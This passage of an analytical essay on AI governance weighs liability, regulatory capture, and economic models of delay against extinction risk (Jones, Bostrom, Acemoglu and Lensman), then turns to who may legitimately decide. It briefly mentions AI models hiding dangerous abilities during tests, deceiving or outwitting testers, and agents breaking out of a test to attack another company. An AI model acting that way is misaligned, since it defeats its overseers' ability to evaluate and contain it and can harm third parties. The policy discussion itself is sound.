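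Instead of government approval, Sacks would rely on product liability, which lets people harmed by a defective product sue its maker (Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Liability suits a technology that nobody understands well, because a court doesn't need to predict the harm. Europe is strengthening its product liability law, and strict liability rules that cover software begin to apply there on 9 December 2026. Mowshowitz and Amodei both think liability alone can't ensure safety. If a company expects a disaster to bankrupt it, liability gives it no more reason to prevent one ten times as large.

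Another version of the argument is that the harms are imaginary. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats the fear of AI as the latest in a long line of mistaken panics. It lists predictions of famine in the 1960s, a population crisis in the 1970s, and a 2019 warning that the next pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions, which it contrasts with the 7 million people Covid killed in three years. The last example is a poor one, because the warning was much closer to the truth than dismissing it would have been. Seven million is the number of confirmed deaths, and the World Health Organization estimated almost 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone.

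It is easy to list false alarms and leave out warnings that proved right, such as those about asbestos and leaded petrol. A list of past extinction warnings will always look reassuring, because nobody would be alive to add one that proved right.

The more careful version of this argument is that legislators should learn what goes wrong before writing detailed rules. It can hold even if the danger is large, as long as early failures are survivable.

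### Would regulation entrench the largest companies?

Sacks has repeatedly accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture. In August he said Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the offices that issue driving licences in the US (Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei*). He repeated the charge on 30 November, when Amodei published his five principles for legislation. Sacks wrote that the principles would impose fixed costs that big labs can absorb, especially if they sell a single family of models, but that this "does not work at all" for the many small custom models that businesses are adopting. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report the exchange and also quote Mustafa Suleyman, head of AI at Microsoft, saying that "there is no path forward without regulation". When several of the world's richest companies ask for rules,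 it is reasonable to ask whether smaller companies would find those rules harder to follow.

A fixed cost doesn't shrink with the size of the company. From the New World's *ai 2027* cites an estimate that a business could need up to 1,140 hours to comply with a rule that would have required AI developers to report to the Commerce Department. At $200 an hour, that comes to $228,000, which is 11% of revenue for a startup with $2 million in revenue and about 0.05% for a company with $500 million. So Sacks is right about any rule that applies to everyone. But the Commerce Department expected no more than 15 companies to meet this rule's thresholds, and startups below them would not have had to pay the cost.

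Amodei answers that his proposals do contain such exemptions. Kahn quotes him saying that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow frontier companies while giving smaller competitors an advantage. The table tests this claim on four imaginary companies, including Halden.

| Company | SB 53 (California) | FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Anthropic's June framework (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
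| **Startup:** 10²⁴ operations, $5 million revenue | None | None | None |
| **Challenger:** 3 × 10²⁵ operations, $600 million revenue | None | None | Outside testing; government can block release |
| **Halden:** 3 × 10²⁶ operations, $2 billion revenue | Safety framework and reports | Registration and annual audit | Outside testing; government can block release |
| **Market leader:** 10²⁷ operations, $50 billion revenue | Safety framework and reports | Continuing assessment | Outside testing; government can block release |

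The startup has no duties under any of the three, so the charge of regulatory capture looks weak for the companies Sacks usually mentions. It looks stronger for the challenger, which is large enough to threaten Anthropic and would face the same tests with about 1% of the market leader's revenue. The FRONTIER Act handles the challenger's case better because its duties grow with the company.

The answer also depends on whether the rules keep the revenue and spending thresholds. In October, Sacks complained that Anthropic's draft bill treated models above 10²⁵ operations as frontier models. He said some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). In November, he similarly said that leading models use about 10²⁷ operations,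 a hundred times that threshold (EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*).

He has a point about compute. Ten thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips can perform 10²⁵ operations in about a month. Renting them for that long costs $15–22 million at $2–3 per chip per hour, a typical price in 2025. A well-funded startup can afford that, and more will be able to as chips improve. A fixed compute threshold will therefore cover smaller and smaller companies unless a revenue or spending threshold exempts them.

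Small companies that customise someone else's model are harder to classify. California's definition of a frontier model counts the computing used for both the original training and later changes, so a startup that adapts a huge open-weight model might have to ask a lawyer whether it has become a frontier developer.

VandeHei and Allen point out that exempting small companies has its own drawback, because safety advocates also worry about small models, especially ones that anybody can download and strip of their safeguards. A legislature therefore can't fully shield startups from the rules without leaving the public exposed to some of the risks from their models.

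Capture can also make rules too weak. Hashim writes that Anthropic's draft reads as though the company's business interests had won out over its safety concerns, and fears that passing it would prevent stronger regulation later. Sacks thinks the same draft covers too many companies. Both could be right, since a law can apply to many companies and require little of the biggest ones.

Aviation, which Amodei takes as his model, has had this problem. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Inspectors who did not depend on Boeing might have helped, but an exemption for small manufacturers would not have.

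The capture argument holds even if the danger is great. A rule that protects Anthropic from competitors without making its models safer is bad at any level of risk. It is worse when the risk is high, because people may believe that someone has dealt with the problem.

### Is a state strong enough to stop AI a danger in itself?

Lind's title compares the fear of extinction to the panic over Covid. The Brownstone Institute, founded by opponents of lockdowns, explains the worry behind such comparisons in more detail in *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic*. It argues that officials can use a harm that hasn't happened yet to justify almost any power, and that a government gets less feedback about its mistakes when it acts to prevent a catastrophe. If the catastrophe doesn't come, officials can say that the policy worked. They can also call failures necessary, make other people bear the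 burden, and keep the evidence secret for security reasons.

Covid provides some evidence for this. Many American schools stayed closed long after schools in much of Europe had reopened, and the federal public health emergency lasted from January 2020 until May 2023. But the emergency did end, and lockdowns confined hundreds of millions of people, while most of the AI proposals would bind a few dozen companies at most.

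To enforce a ban under MIRI's draft treaty, inspectors would have to monitor every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and someone would have to act when a country refused. Yudkowsky has suggested airstrikes on rogue training sites, as Sexton notes. A person who thinks the alternative is extinction may accept that, but others have reason to count it as a harm, because a government that can find and destroy any data centre could also use that ability against its critics.

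The events of June 2026 are better evidence than Covid because they concern AI. The Internet Governance Project describes critics who complained that the government's review of new models had no written standards, used classified benchmarks, and gave companies no way to appeal. These critics also feared that officials would punish companies that declined to join a supposedly voluntary scheme. The Commerce Department banned two Anthropic models with immediate effect, and the ban lasted 18 days.

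These events support the fear of arbitrary power, but they also weaken the case against new laws, because the government did all this without one. If Congress doesn't legislate, officials can still improvise with powers it wrote for other purposes. A statute could require written reasons and set a time limit, as the FRONTIER Act does for its suspension orders. An opponent can reply that officials would keep their old powers and gain the new ones. That is true unless the statute also limits the old powers, and none of the main proposals makes that its central aim.

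This argument holds even if the technical risk is high. The more powerful AI becomes, the more it matters who can switch it off, and a government that decides which models may exist could reserve the best ones for itself. Leaving a single company with that power would be no safer.

### Why are accelerationists also in a hurry?

People who oppose strong rules also want to act quickly. The Trump administration wants American "dominance" in AI, with data centres built quickly and a federal policy that overrides state laws, an agenda that Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* describes with some hostility. State legislators introduced more than a thousand AI bills in 2025. Accelerationists want Congress to act before many more of them pass, because a law becomes difficult to repeal once companies have hired people to comply with it and officials have built careers on enforcing it. Sexton, who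 is not an accelerationist, also wants a single federal standard.

The problem for frontier developers is smaller than the number of bills suggests. Most state bills never pass, and most concern other subjects, such as deepfakes. The three state measures on frontier models are so similar that a company that complies with one already meets most of the requirements of the other two.

The other deadline is to build advanced AI before a rival does. This makes sense only if coming second would be very harmful, and the usual reason to think so is that the leader's AI would speed up its own development until nobody could catch up. Sacks said in August 2025 that this was not happening. If he was right, the United States could recover from losing the lead for a few months and would have less reason to hurry. If he was wrong, the race matters as much as accelerationists say, but so does the fear that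 AI will improve faster than anyone can learn to control it.

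## Can the cost of delay be weighed against the risk of catastrophe?

Accelerationists such as Andreessen count the people who die while regulation delays a cure, while those focused on extinction count everyone alive, since extinction would kill them all. Both harms are measured in deaths, so a short calculation can compare them.

About 60 million people die each year. If AI would prevent a fraction f of those deaths, a one-year delay loses f × 60 million lives. Extinction would kill about 8.2 billion people, so a delay that lowers the chance of extinction by r saves r × 8.2 billion lives on average. The lives lost and saved are equal when r = f × 60 million ÷ 8.2 billion, which is about 0.73 percentage points times f.

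If AI would prevent a tenth of all deaths, a year's delay saves lives on balance when it cuts the chance of extinction by more than 0.073 percentage points, or about 1 in 1,400. If AI would prevent every death, the cut has to exceed 0.73 points, or about 1 in 140. The threshold is lower for shorter delays. The AI Futures Project expects Amodei's waiting period to cause a two-month delay, which would break even at 0.12 points even if AI would prevent every death.

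These thresholds are low for anyone who thinks the danger is large. For someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10%, a year's delay is justified if the safety work done in that year removes about a fourteenth of the risk, even in the case most favourable to speed. But someone who puts the chance at 0.5% could not justify the delay in that case, because removing the whole risk would save fewer lives than would be lost by waiting.

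### What moves the break-even point?

The calculation counts every death equally, although most people who die of ordinary causes are old. If AI would give each of them 10 more years, and extinction would take 40 years from the average person, the threshold falls to a quarter of its original value.

The break-even point rises back to about 0.73 points if AI would greatly extend the lives of people now living. Someone who dies at 80, a year before a treatment that adds centuries, loses about as much as a child would, and AI would prevent nearly every death that matters to the calculation. A permanent ban would then do much more harm than a short delay, because everyone alive would miss the treatment.

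Counting future generations greatly reduces how much a delay must lower the risk to be justified. If humanity would otherwise last another 10,000 years, with 130 million births a year, extinction would prevent 1.3 trillion lives. A year's delay would then be worthwhile if it cut the risk by 1 in 22,000. This doesn't justify waiting forever, because something else could destroy humanity in the meantime. In the model in Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), waiting is worthwhile only while safety work lowers the risk from AI faster than those other dangers accumulate. Binder was surprised by how easily accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity.

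Delay that does nothing to reduce the risk of catastrophe leads to deaths and has no benefit, whether that risk is 1% or 90%. Someone who puts the risk at 90% and thinks safety research is hopeless has a reason never to build superintelligence, but no reason to build it a year later.

### Jones: how much risk is prosperity worth?

Counting deaths leaves out wealth, so the economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction a society should accept for faster growth. In his simplest model, AI raises growth to 10% a year and carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year of use. Americans today value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times average annual consumption per person. That multiple rises as people get richer, because extra money matters less to them and staying alive matters more. In the model, society should stop using the AI when the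 multiple reaches the growth rate divided by the annual risk, which is ten in this case.

When society should stop using the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a parameter called γ (gamma). When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. Society should then use the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. But if the annual risk doubles to 2%, it is best not to start. When γ is 2, well-being has a ceiling. On Jones's numbers, life in the United States already scores 6 out of a possible 7, so even infinite wealth could raise well-being by only a sixth. Society should then stop after four and a half years, with consumption 57% higher and a 4% chance of extinction.

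Jones also considers a single gamble, in which society faces the whole risk at once and, if it survives, keeps the benefits. The table gives the largest chance of extinction worth accepting. "Longer lives" means that AI halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| Value of γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
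|---|---|---|---|---|
| **About 1** | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| **2** | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| **3** | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

If AI only makes people richer, the result depends mainly on γ. If AI also makes them live longer, the fall in mortality matters more, because the benefit of extra years of life isn't capped the way the benefit of extra money is.

Caring more about the future can then either lower or raise the acceptable risk. With infinite consumption and γ at 2, a lower discount rate cuts it from 7.1% to 3.1% if lives stay the same length, but raises it from 30% to 91% if they get longer, since future generations would live longer too. The 91% figure is hard to take as advice because it assumes that a society without AI will never halve its death rate, however many centuries it has. Jones acknowledges that he also leaves out the possibility of waiting until AI is safer.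 Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma'*, added that possibility to the model and, after correcting an error in the code in 2025, found that a pause is sometimes the best choice.

### Acemoglu and Lensman: how fast should a risky technology spread?

Jones's model assumes that society knows the odds of catastrophe. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) examines what society should do while it is still learning them. In this model, the economy has many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20% chance that the new technology is disastrous. If it is, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average, and half of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back.

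On these numbers, each year without a disaster lowers the 20% slightly, to about 8% after 20 years and about 3% after 40. Sectors should therefore adopt the technology gradually, starting where it could do least damage. If the old technology improves by 2% a year, full adoption takes about 40 years when the new one improves by 2.6% a year and almost 60 years when it improves by 3.8%.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a better technology should spread more slowly because they assume that damage grows with the technology's power, and set it at one to five times what a sector produces. The result depends on this ratio of irreversible damage to output. When the damage is smaller than the output, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

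Supporters of regulation can also point out that firms in the model adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. One remedy is to keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen. This looks closer to the EU's rules for high-risk uses than to a limit on training.

Accelerationists can object that society in the model learns equally fast however few sectors use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman concede that early use might teach people how to use it safely, which would favour experiments. People worried about superintelligence object instead that years without a disaster are reassuring only if the disaster could have happened during them. If the danger begins with models that can outwit their developers, decades of safe experience with weaker models are poor evidence that the stronger ones are safe. The calculation also works only if the technology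 improves by less than 4% a year, the rate at which society discounts the future, so it doesn't apply to the 10% growth that Jones considers.

### Bostrom: when should people now living want superintelligence?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book did much to spread the fear of superintelligence, so accelerationists were pleased when he published a paper that seemed to favour speed. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) counts only the interests of people who already exist. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, a launch with a chance x of killing everyone is worth it when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, so people should accept any risk below 97%. If superintelligence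 would add only 20 years to each life, the limit falls to 33%.

In practice people can also wait, so Bostrom works out how long they should. The table gives some of his answers, before he adjusts for discounting or the quality of life.

| Yearly fall in the risk from safety work | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
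| **A hundredth** | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14 years |
| **A tenth** | Launch now | 8 months | 9 years | 16 years |
| **Half** | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| **Nine-tenths** | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2 years |

How long to wait depends mostly on how fast safety research progresses. The wait is longest at intermediate rates, because waiting achieves little when progress is very slow and the work is soon done when it is very fast. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once developers have the finished system to study, so he suggests moving quickly until it exists and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Accelerationists can cite his advice to move quickly, and supporters of pacing can cite the pause he recommends before deployment.

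One of Bostrom's simplifications makes the waits too short. To get a life expectancy of 40 years, he assumes that one person in 40 dies every year, which would be over 200 million deaths. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year. The difference matters most for short delays. Suppose the starting risk is 20% and safety work removes a tenth of it each year. The first year then removes two percentage points, well above the break-even of 0.73, yet Bostrom's formula gives a wait of only eight months. With the actual death rate, it gives about 11 years. That is too long, because people now living will die at a higher rate as they age, but the correct wait is still years rather than months.

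Other critics object to whose interests he counts. Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, calls the paper an argument for accelerationism and finds that position abhorrent. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit pointed out that existing people also want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, which a count of their own life-years leaves out. Another commenter said the same reasoning implies that earlier generations should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality.

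Bostrom replied that he was working out what follows from one part of ethics and doesn't endorse this standpoint as the whole truth. That is a fair defence, but it also means that nobody can cite the 97% figure as his advice. According to the paper, the analysis does not imply support for any particular policy.

### Too early or too late

Acemoglu and Lensman model a society that tries to find out whether a technology is dangerous while it can still switch back, and Bostrom models developers who try to make superintelligence safer before they launch it. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described why such timing is hard. Early in a technology's development, nobody knows enough about its effects to regulate it well. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote, in a passage that *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*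 (2025) quotes. By the time the effects are clear, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

Supporters of early rules stress how hard it becomes to change course later, for example once people have downloaded a model's weights. Opponents argue that regulators know too little early on, and can point to the first draft of the AI Act, in which the EU failed to anticipate ChatGPT.

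People can also use the late stage as an argument against strict rules. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) argues that AI is already so widespread that strict regulation would mostly shut down good uses, such as scientific research, without eliminating malicious ones. This argument is persuasive for today's chatbots but much less so for models that no one has trained yet, because those are still at the early stage, when change is easy.

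Another response is to rely on liability, as Sacks suggests. Gans's *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* finds that liability after the fact works better than restrictions in advance in many scenarios, though the best approach depends on how large the harm could be relative to the benefits. Extinction is the extreme case, in which no one would be left to bring a claim.

Collingridge's remedy for his dilemma was to make decisions that people can correct later, rather than try to predict a technology's effects. Economists use the term "option value" for the benefit of being able to decide later, with better information.

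For example, a government might have to decide whether to allow the release of an AI model. There is a 90% chance that the model is safe and will bring benefits worth 100, and a 10% chance that it is dangerous and will do damage worth 1,000. Allowing the release has an expected value of −10, so the government should forbid it if it must decide today. But if a three-month test would reveal whether the model is dangerous, and the delay would forfeit benefits worth 5, the government can test the model first and release it only if it is safe. This plan has an expected value of 85. If the test fails to show whether the model is safe, the government has lost 5 and faces the same decision as before.

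People who want restraint say that a pause keeps options open, because humanity can build superintelligence later but cannot undo extinction. Accelerationists reply that a pause can close options too. According to Bostrom, a temporary pause could become a permanent ban, the work could move to less cooperative countries, or chips could accumulate and lead to a sudden jump in capability. People also learn from using AI. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how businesses adopt AI, shows that expecting better AI soon can be a reason for a firm to wait, but that what the firm learns from using today's AI can outweigh that reason.

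Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, propose that governments build the capacity to regulate advanced AI now and decide later how much to use it. They think this makes sense for both optimists and pessimists. Their argument makes a good case for hiring evaluators and developing ways to verify compliance, which cost little compared with a pause. It won't satisfy people who fear state power, because they see a government's ability to stop AI research as a danger in itself.

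### Would anyone use the time well?

The case for delay depends on how much a year of safety research reduces the risk, which nobody has measured. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) works through a scenario based on the AI Futures Project's judgements. In it, developing top-expert-level AI at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. If a company first devoted all its computing power to safety research and finished the AI up to a year late, the risk could fall to 8%, and customers would lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. That 67-point fall is about 90 times the reduction needed to offset a one-year delay, even if AI would prevent every death.

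But this result depends on how productive safety research is. If it is less than 57% as productive as in the scenario, no policy can both keep the risk to about 1% a month and finish within a year of the original date.

What companies do during a pause matters as much as its length. Gan distinguishes the danger of moving to a stronger model, which stops during a pause, from the danger of using existing models, which continues. A company that spends the pause serving customers gains no new protection, while the danger from existing models adds up.

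Competition makes it less likely that the time gained by delay will be used well. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a catastrophe that would hit all competitors equally does not affect any competitor's decision about when to deploy, so the prospect of a worse catastrophe would not slow the race. Jones and Bostrom calculate what a single decision-maker should choose, but there is no single decision-maker.

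### Numbers, values and trust

Some of the sharpest disagreements about delay are about numbers. Bostrom's formula gives the same answer as Yudkowsky, "never", if the risk is 99% and safety work achieves nothing, though the two seem far apart. Andreessen differs from both because he puts the risk near zero. Evidence could narrow these disagreements, for instance by showing how many deaths AI prevents or whether new safety methods work on stronger models. Forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive also matter, because they indicate how much time is left to gather that evidence. Some people doubt that anyone can put a trustworthy probability on extinction, and for them the calculations can only show which assumptions matter.

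Other disagreements are about values, so better measurements won't settle them. They include how much future generations count and whether 1,400 years of life are worth 35 times as much as 40. The parameter γ is partly empirical, since economists can observe how people trade money against a risk of death. But those people were risking their own lives, and whether the same rate should apply to the end of humanity is a moral question.

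The remaining disagreement is about whether governments and companies would use a delay well. Two people can agree on the risk and on the value of every life but still differ because one expects a year of careful research and the other expects a year of paperwork while China catches up. A legislature can make the first outcome more likely by requiring companies to move computing power into safety research during a waiting period and to show evaluators the results before it ends.

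## Why is the question of who may decide separate from how dangerous AI is?

An economist can calculate how much risk of extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth, but the calculation doesn't give anyone the right to accept that risk on everyone else's behalf. Whether someone has that right is a question of legitimacy, which depends on who decides and how. Legitimacy is separate from whether the decision is a good one. A parliament can follow every procedure and pass a law that fails, and a general who seizes power can set good speed limits.

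Technical risk is a matter of fact. For example, whether a model will hide a dangerous ability during a test depends on the model and the test, and no vote can change the answer. People may be badly wrong about the answer, or have no way to find it yet, but that doesn't make it a question of who has the authority to decide.

### Four tests of a legitimate decision

Political philosophers disagree about what makes power legitimate. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, collects the main accounts, and four tests cover most of what they ask for:

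- **Authority:** The people affected gave the decider the power to decide, directly or through representatives. For Jürgen Habermas, legitimate law has to come out of discussion among free and equal citizens.
- **Accountability:** Outsiders can find out what the decider did, demand an explanation and impose a penalty. Mark Bovens treats these as the three parts of accountability.
- **Reasons:** The decider gives reasons that the people affected could accept, even if they would have chosen differently. This test comes from John Rawls, who thought that citizens must be able to follow the justification for the power over them.
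- **Challenge:** The people affected can contest the decision and get it reversed. Philip Pettit argues that a person with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time.

Expertise does not give someone the right to decide. David Estlund calls the step from "she knows best" to "she is in charge" the expert/boss fallacy. A surgeon may know which operation a patient needs but still needs the patient's consent. The same applies to the scientists at AI companies and to the safety researchers who want to stop them.

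Joseph Raz gives expertise more weight. On his account, an authority is legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have good reason to do, so a good track record can be enough, though nobody has one in managing superintelligence. Legitimacy then depends partly on facts about the decider, but not on how dangerous AI is. People also have to be able to check the record. Central banks roughly meet that condition. Few voters follow monetary policy, but anyone can look up the inflation rate, and the legislature that gave the bank its powers can take them back.

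### What if everyone agreed about the danger?

Suppose that every government, company and citizen accepts a study that puts the chance of human extinction from the next generation of AI at 10%. The expected death toll would be 820 million, including about 34 million people in the United States. Everyone would agree about the technical risk, but they could still disagree about who may act on the estimate.

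| Decider | Authority from those at risk | Accountability | Reasons | Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **US president** | From American voters only | Elections, impeachment | Can often keep them secret | Courts, or the next president |
| **US Congress** | From American voters only | Elections | Public debates and votes | Courts, or repeal |
| **Treaty body** | From member governments, some of them unelected | Weak, and only through governments | Depends on the treaty | Slow, by renegotiation or withdrawal |
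| **AI companies** | None from the public | Shareholders, courts | Few legal duties to give any | New laws, if they come in time |

No decider in the table passes every test for everyone at risk. Congress does well on accountability and reasons, but Americans are only about 4% of the people who might die. A treaty body could represent far more people, but almost none of them could remove its officials. The president could act immediately, which matters if the danger is close, but could also act for bad reasons that nobody would see for years. The 10% figure isn't enough to decide which test to relax.

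Knowing how dangerous AI is doesn't settle what to do, either. Some people would accept a 10% risk to cure most diseases and others wouldn't accept it for anything, so someone has to choose. The tests apply equally to someone who lets the work continue and someone who stops it, because continuing means accepting the risk for 8.2 billion people.

Suppose researchers prove that AI can never escape human control or cause extinction. Three companies sell systems that do most office work, and one of them also sells software that picks targets for an air force. An office worker in Manila has no shares in these companies and no vote in the country that regulates them. The systems do exactly what their owners want, but that does not protect anyone else. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that an AI can be perfectly aligned with the organisation that runs it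 and still produce bad outcomes if that organisation's goals conflict with other people's. Its example is trading software that obeys the letter of financial rules while exploiting the market.

An accelerationist can reply that nobody voted on the tractor or the spreadsheet either. Buyers chose them, and requiring public permission for every such change would leave the old firms in charge forever. This is a good reply for most products but a poor one for targeting software, because the buyer is a government and the people it is used against are not customers. The accelerationist might still win the argument, but it is about who may decide, and it continues even though everyone in it agrees that there is no risk of extinction.

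### Four combinations of belief

If the questions are separate, people should hold every combination of views about them, and they do.

An article in Common Dreams, an American left-wing news site, argues that AI is very dangerous and also objects to how decisions about it are made. AI systems have pursued the goals they were given by methods their makers did not anticipate or control. The article calls this "dangerous enough" without claiming that machines have wills of their own. It also raises the question of whom AI should be aligned with, since a system that perfectly obeys a dictator is no comfort to the dictator's subjects. It objects that companies are building systems that could reorganise work, information and political power, and that they are doing so without the consent of the people who will live with the results.

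Nick Bostrom's "Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019) argues from great danger and gives much less weight to process. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) describes the argument in detail. Bostrom considers the possibility that some future invention will, by default, destroy civilisation. Stabilising such a world might take worldwide real-time surveillance, in some scenarios before the invention exists. He imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, while officers watch the feeds and can send police or drones. Bostrom is working out what safety would require if the hypothesis were true. Even so, he justifies this power almost entirely by the size of the danger, and very little by the consent of the people wearing the tags.

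Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), replying to the one-sentence statement on extinction risk of May 2023, think extinction is less pressing but care a great deal about how decisions about AI are made. In their view, the greatest risks from technology have come from people who control it and use it to gather power and wealth, and the company leaders who signed the statement were best placed to use AI that way. They would first ask whether there is "a democratic majority for creating such systems at all".

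Many effective accelerationists worry neither about how dangerous AI is nor about who may decide. *The paradox of AI accelerationism and the promise of public interest AI*, an editorial in favour of democratically accountable AI, describes them as dismissing existential risk and fearing stagnation more than uncontrolled progress. If stagnation is the main danger, every hearing and consultation adds to it by causing delay. In the best version of this view, consent still matters, but people give it by buying a technology, and a market counts those choices more accurately than an election does.

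### May a government coerce people because of a forecast?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that a government that restricts people's freedom because of a forecast owes them an explanation, unlike someone who quotes odds on a horse race. The government can only get that explanation from the forecaster. They rely on the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They identify three ways a forecaster could convince a sceptic and argue that none of them works for extinction by AI.

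One way to estimate a risk is induction, or counting past cases. An insurer can estimate a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers. There is no similar set of cases for AI. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as comparisons, but none of these indicates whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

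Another way to estimate a risk is to deduce it from a reliable theory. This works for asteroids because astronomers can extrapolate the frequency of large impacts from thousands of observed small ones, and can use physics to estimate how large an impact would wreck agriculture worldwide. The nearest equivalent for AI relies on the much shakier assumption that a human-level system needs about as much computation as a human brain. That assumption has no bearing on whether anyone would lose control of the system.

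Some estimates of the risk of extinction from AI rest on subjective judgement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures that look like zero on a chart of the results. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another, with money for those who succeeded, but few changed their minds.

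Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's record on other questions can't show that these numbers are reliable. They compare a perfect forecaster with one who is identical except that she never gives a probability below 1%. Under one common scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the perfect forecaster was better. They conclude that a habit of exaggerating small risks is undetectable.

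This goes too far, because the figure assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, about 100,000 would be enough, and only about 1,000 of those would matter. Of 1,000 events to which the cautious forecaster gave a 1% chance, about five would happen instead of the expected ten. So researchers can catch people who exaggerate ordinary small risks, but they still can't tell whether skill on those questions carries over to forecasting extinction, which is the more important half of the objection.

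Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and they oppose restrictions on AI development, which they call unnecessary and likely to increase the danger. On the essay's page at their site, then called AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander asked how they could be confident that restrictions would raise the risk if nobody can estimate it. Englander added that a policy should help whether the risk is high or low.

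They also put the burden of proof entirely on those who want restrictions, because restrictions limit freedom. But a developer that exposes people to a risk of death also limits their freedom, for reasons many of them could reasonably reject. Those people can therefore object on the same principle that protects the developer from a speculative ban.

A rule can have a good public justification that doesn't depend on an estimate of the probability of extinction. After OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked another company, a legislator could defend a requirement to isolate models during testing by describing what happened, and almost anyone could accept that reason. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore strong against a long ban based on someone's estimate of a 10% chance of extinction, but weak against most of the milder proposals.

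### Who defines the catastrophe?

Cremer and Kemp object to the definition of existential catastrophe, which is a more basic issue than the numbers. The tradition they criticise defines it as any permanent failure to realise humanity's potential, and the tradition's founders measured potential by technology. Under this definition, a billion years of fair and peaceful life on Earth without major new inventions would count as a catastrophe, just as extinction in a nuclear war would.

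Cremer and Kemp trace this to three beliefs: that people becoming something more than human has great value, that one should maximise total well-being in the universe, and that effects on the distant future matter most. Few people hold all three. In one survey they cite, under a quarter of philosophers were consequentialists, a group that includes utilitarians. Definitions that refer only to "potential" or "prospects" avoid the explicit commitment to technology, but someone still has to decide which prospects are worth having.

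Cremer and Kemp propose that researchers study what could kill large numbers of people separately from the ethical question of which futures are good. Citizens would then judge the policies that researchers recommend, for instance in assemblies that hear evidence and deliberate. Cremer and Kemp argue that everyone has a claim to be heard because everyone's future is at stake. They also think that large, varied groups make fewer mistakes than small, similar ones, and that voters are a safeguard against extreme measures because they would suffer the consequences.

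Cremer and Kemp answer the objection that scholars only write papers by arguing that those papers have reached people with power. They point to a report by the UN Secretary-General that took up the idea of existential risk and to a think tank that passes scholars' advice to the British government. Their argument has held up, since people who share the scholars' concerns now run safety teams at frontier companies and draft bills.

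The claim about better judgement is weaker. Cremer and Kemp rely on a mathematical result by Lu Hong and Scott Page that a varied group outperforms a group of the best individuals. The result assumes that everyone in the group wants the same thing and recognises a better answer when they see one. But people disagree about what they want from AI, and nobody can recognise a correct forecast of extinction in advance. An assembly is a good way to find out which risks citizens will accept, but it has no special ability to tell whether a model will deceive its testers.

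Citizens may also be too cautious. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge the complaint that the public fears genetically modified crops and nuclear power too much, and the fear of nuclear power probably caused deaths. But a public that makes a serious mistake about its own future has still decided for itself, so the mistake counts against democracy only if a decision must be right to be legitimate.

### On whose terms is AI safe?

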